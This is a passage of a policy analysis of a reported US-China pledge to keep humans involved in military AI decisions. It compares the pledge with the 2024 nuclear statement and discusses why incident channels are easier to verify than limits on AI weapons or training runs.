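Beijing changed its position before making the pledge. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at the Geneva talks a month earlier. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks organised by Brookings and Tsinghua University with laying the groundwork for the pledge. Brookings is praising its own project, but China's reversal suggests that a refusal in one official meeting need not be final.

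This narrow statement does not cover the systems that detect a missile, judge whether it is real and advise a president what to do. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A president with six minutes to decide and a high-confidence recommendation from an AI system would still make the decision, but perhaps not very freely. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could also strengthen human control in suitable roles.

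### What Bessent's account adds

Bessent's account from Shenzhen extends beyond nuclear weapons to "any military decisions", though he went on to speak only of "major" actions and operations. AsiaOne's summary of the interview also mentions "other safeguards" but does not name any.

China has still not publicly confirmed the pledge to Washington. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did tell a UN meeting in Geneva in June that weapons should remain under human control, according to Baptista and Chen. He was stating a general position, but it is consistent with the pledge and makes Bessent's account more plausible. Officials could put the pledge in the action plan for "strategic stability" that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, according to Xinhua.

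| | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Military pledge, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it public | Both governments | Bessent, in a television interview |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions in general, or only "major" operations |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be "involved" |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes | None by early December |

"Control" is a stronger word than "involved". If an AI system proposes 200 targets an hour to one officer, who must approve each, the officer has 18 seconds per target, too little time to check whether a building is a barracks or a school. The officer is involved in every strike, but the AI system has in effect chosen the targets. Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. A usable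 definition might set a minimum review time or require that the officer see the evidence behind each recommendation.

"Major" is just as flexible, and the size of an operation is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to automate. CNAS (2022) pointed out that some shipboard defence systems can already act without a human decision. An admiral would call such a system's shooting down an incoming missile a minor action, and waiting for approval might sink the ship. But if the system mistook a Chinese patrol aircraft in the Taiwan Strait for a missile, shooting it down could start a war.

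Melanie Sisson of Brookings offers a better test, based on the target. In the proposals that Baptista and Chen describe, she would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. These rules would allow a ship to keep its automatic defences but prevent an AI agent from deciding by itself to switch off a city's electricity. Neither government has endorsed either proposal.

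### Does conduct fit the pledge?

The US and Chinese militaries are both giving AI a larger role. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Baptista and Chen also cite Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. This doesn't break a promise to keep humans involved, but each step gives them more machine output to check.

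American conduct since Shenzhen points in the same direction. On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, and the governments left open whether the result will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and aims for it to start work by October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

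Both steps are consistent with what Bessent said. A drone command can require an officer to approve every attack, and a government can keep a promise while opposing a treaty that would make it compulsory. But if Washington wanted the pledge to restrict its forces, it could have said so in Geneva and offered the Shenzhen wording as a model. Its preference for a slow, nonbinding process suggests that it sees the pledge as a statement of what it already intends to do. The new command's rules of engagement will be better evidence, if the Pentagon publishes them.

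### Why a warning needs less checking than a limit

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and see more of what the other is doing. They would not slow either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no verification or enforcement.

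An incident channel doesn't need inspectors because a broken promise does the other side little harm. If Beijing hides an accident, Washington is roughly where it would have been with no channel, except that some officials may have taken the silence as a good sign. Neither government gains a military advantage by sending warnings, so neither has to worry that honesty will put it behind. The receiver can also check much of what it hears against the damage on its own networks. It has only one incident to check, and the sender wants to be believed. The 1971 agreement worked on the same basis and did not provide for inspections.

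Even sceptics can accept crisis channels. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports them because they would not constrain American developers, but it warns against any drift towards enforceable limits.

A government that complies with a limit can lose if the other cheats, for example if only one side's commanders wait for human approval. Each side therefore needs to know what the other's weapons do, which is very hard to verify, unlike the number of missile silos, which satellites can count. The same drone can wait for an officer or choose its own target, depending on a software setting that its owner could change after an inspection. For a more reliable check, inspectors would need to read the code and watch it in use, which would also show them how to defeat the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that checking limits on AI in nuclear forces would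 remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

Even if the two governments make parallel statements, each still has to find out whether the other is complying, as China-US Focus notes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

Limits on training are somewhat easier to check, since training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. Suppose the two governments banned any training run that needs 100,000 advanced chips for a month. Inspectors could visit the large data centres, but they would have to tell training apart from ordinary work, because the same chips can also run existing models for customers. A government with 10,000 undeclared chips could finish the banned run in ten months, if the work divided neatly. Inspectors would also need to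 find sites a tenth the size of the declared ones, and smugglers already hide chips from the US government. Better training methods would make inspection harder each year, because the same model would need fewer chips.

The two governments could make the military pledge slightly easier to judge without admitting inspectors. Each could publish a list of the actions that a human must approve, and foreign officers could compare the list with what they see in exercises and at sea. This would show whether Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by "involved", though it would not reveal a hidden setting in a drone.
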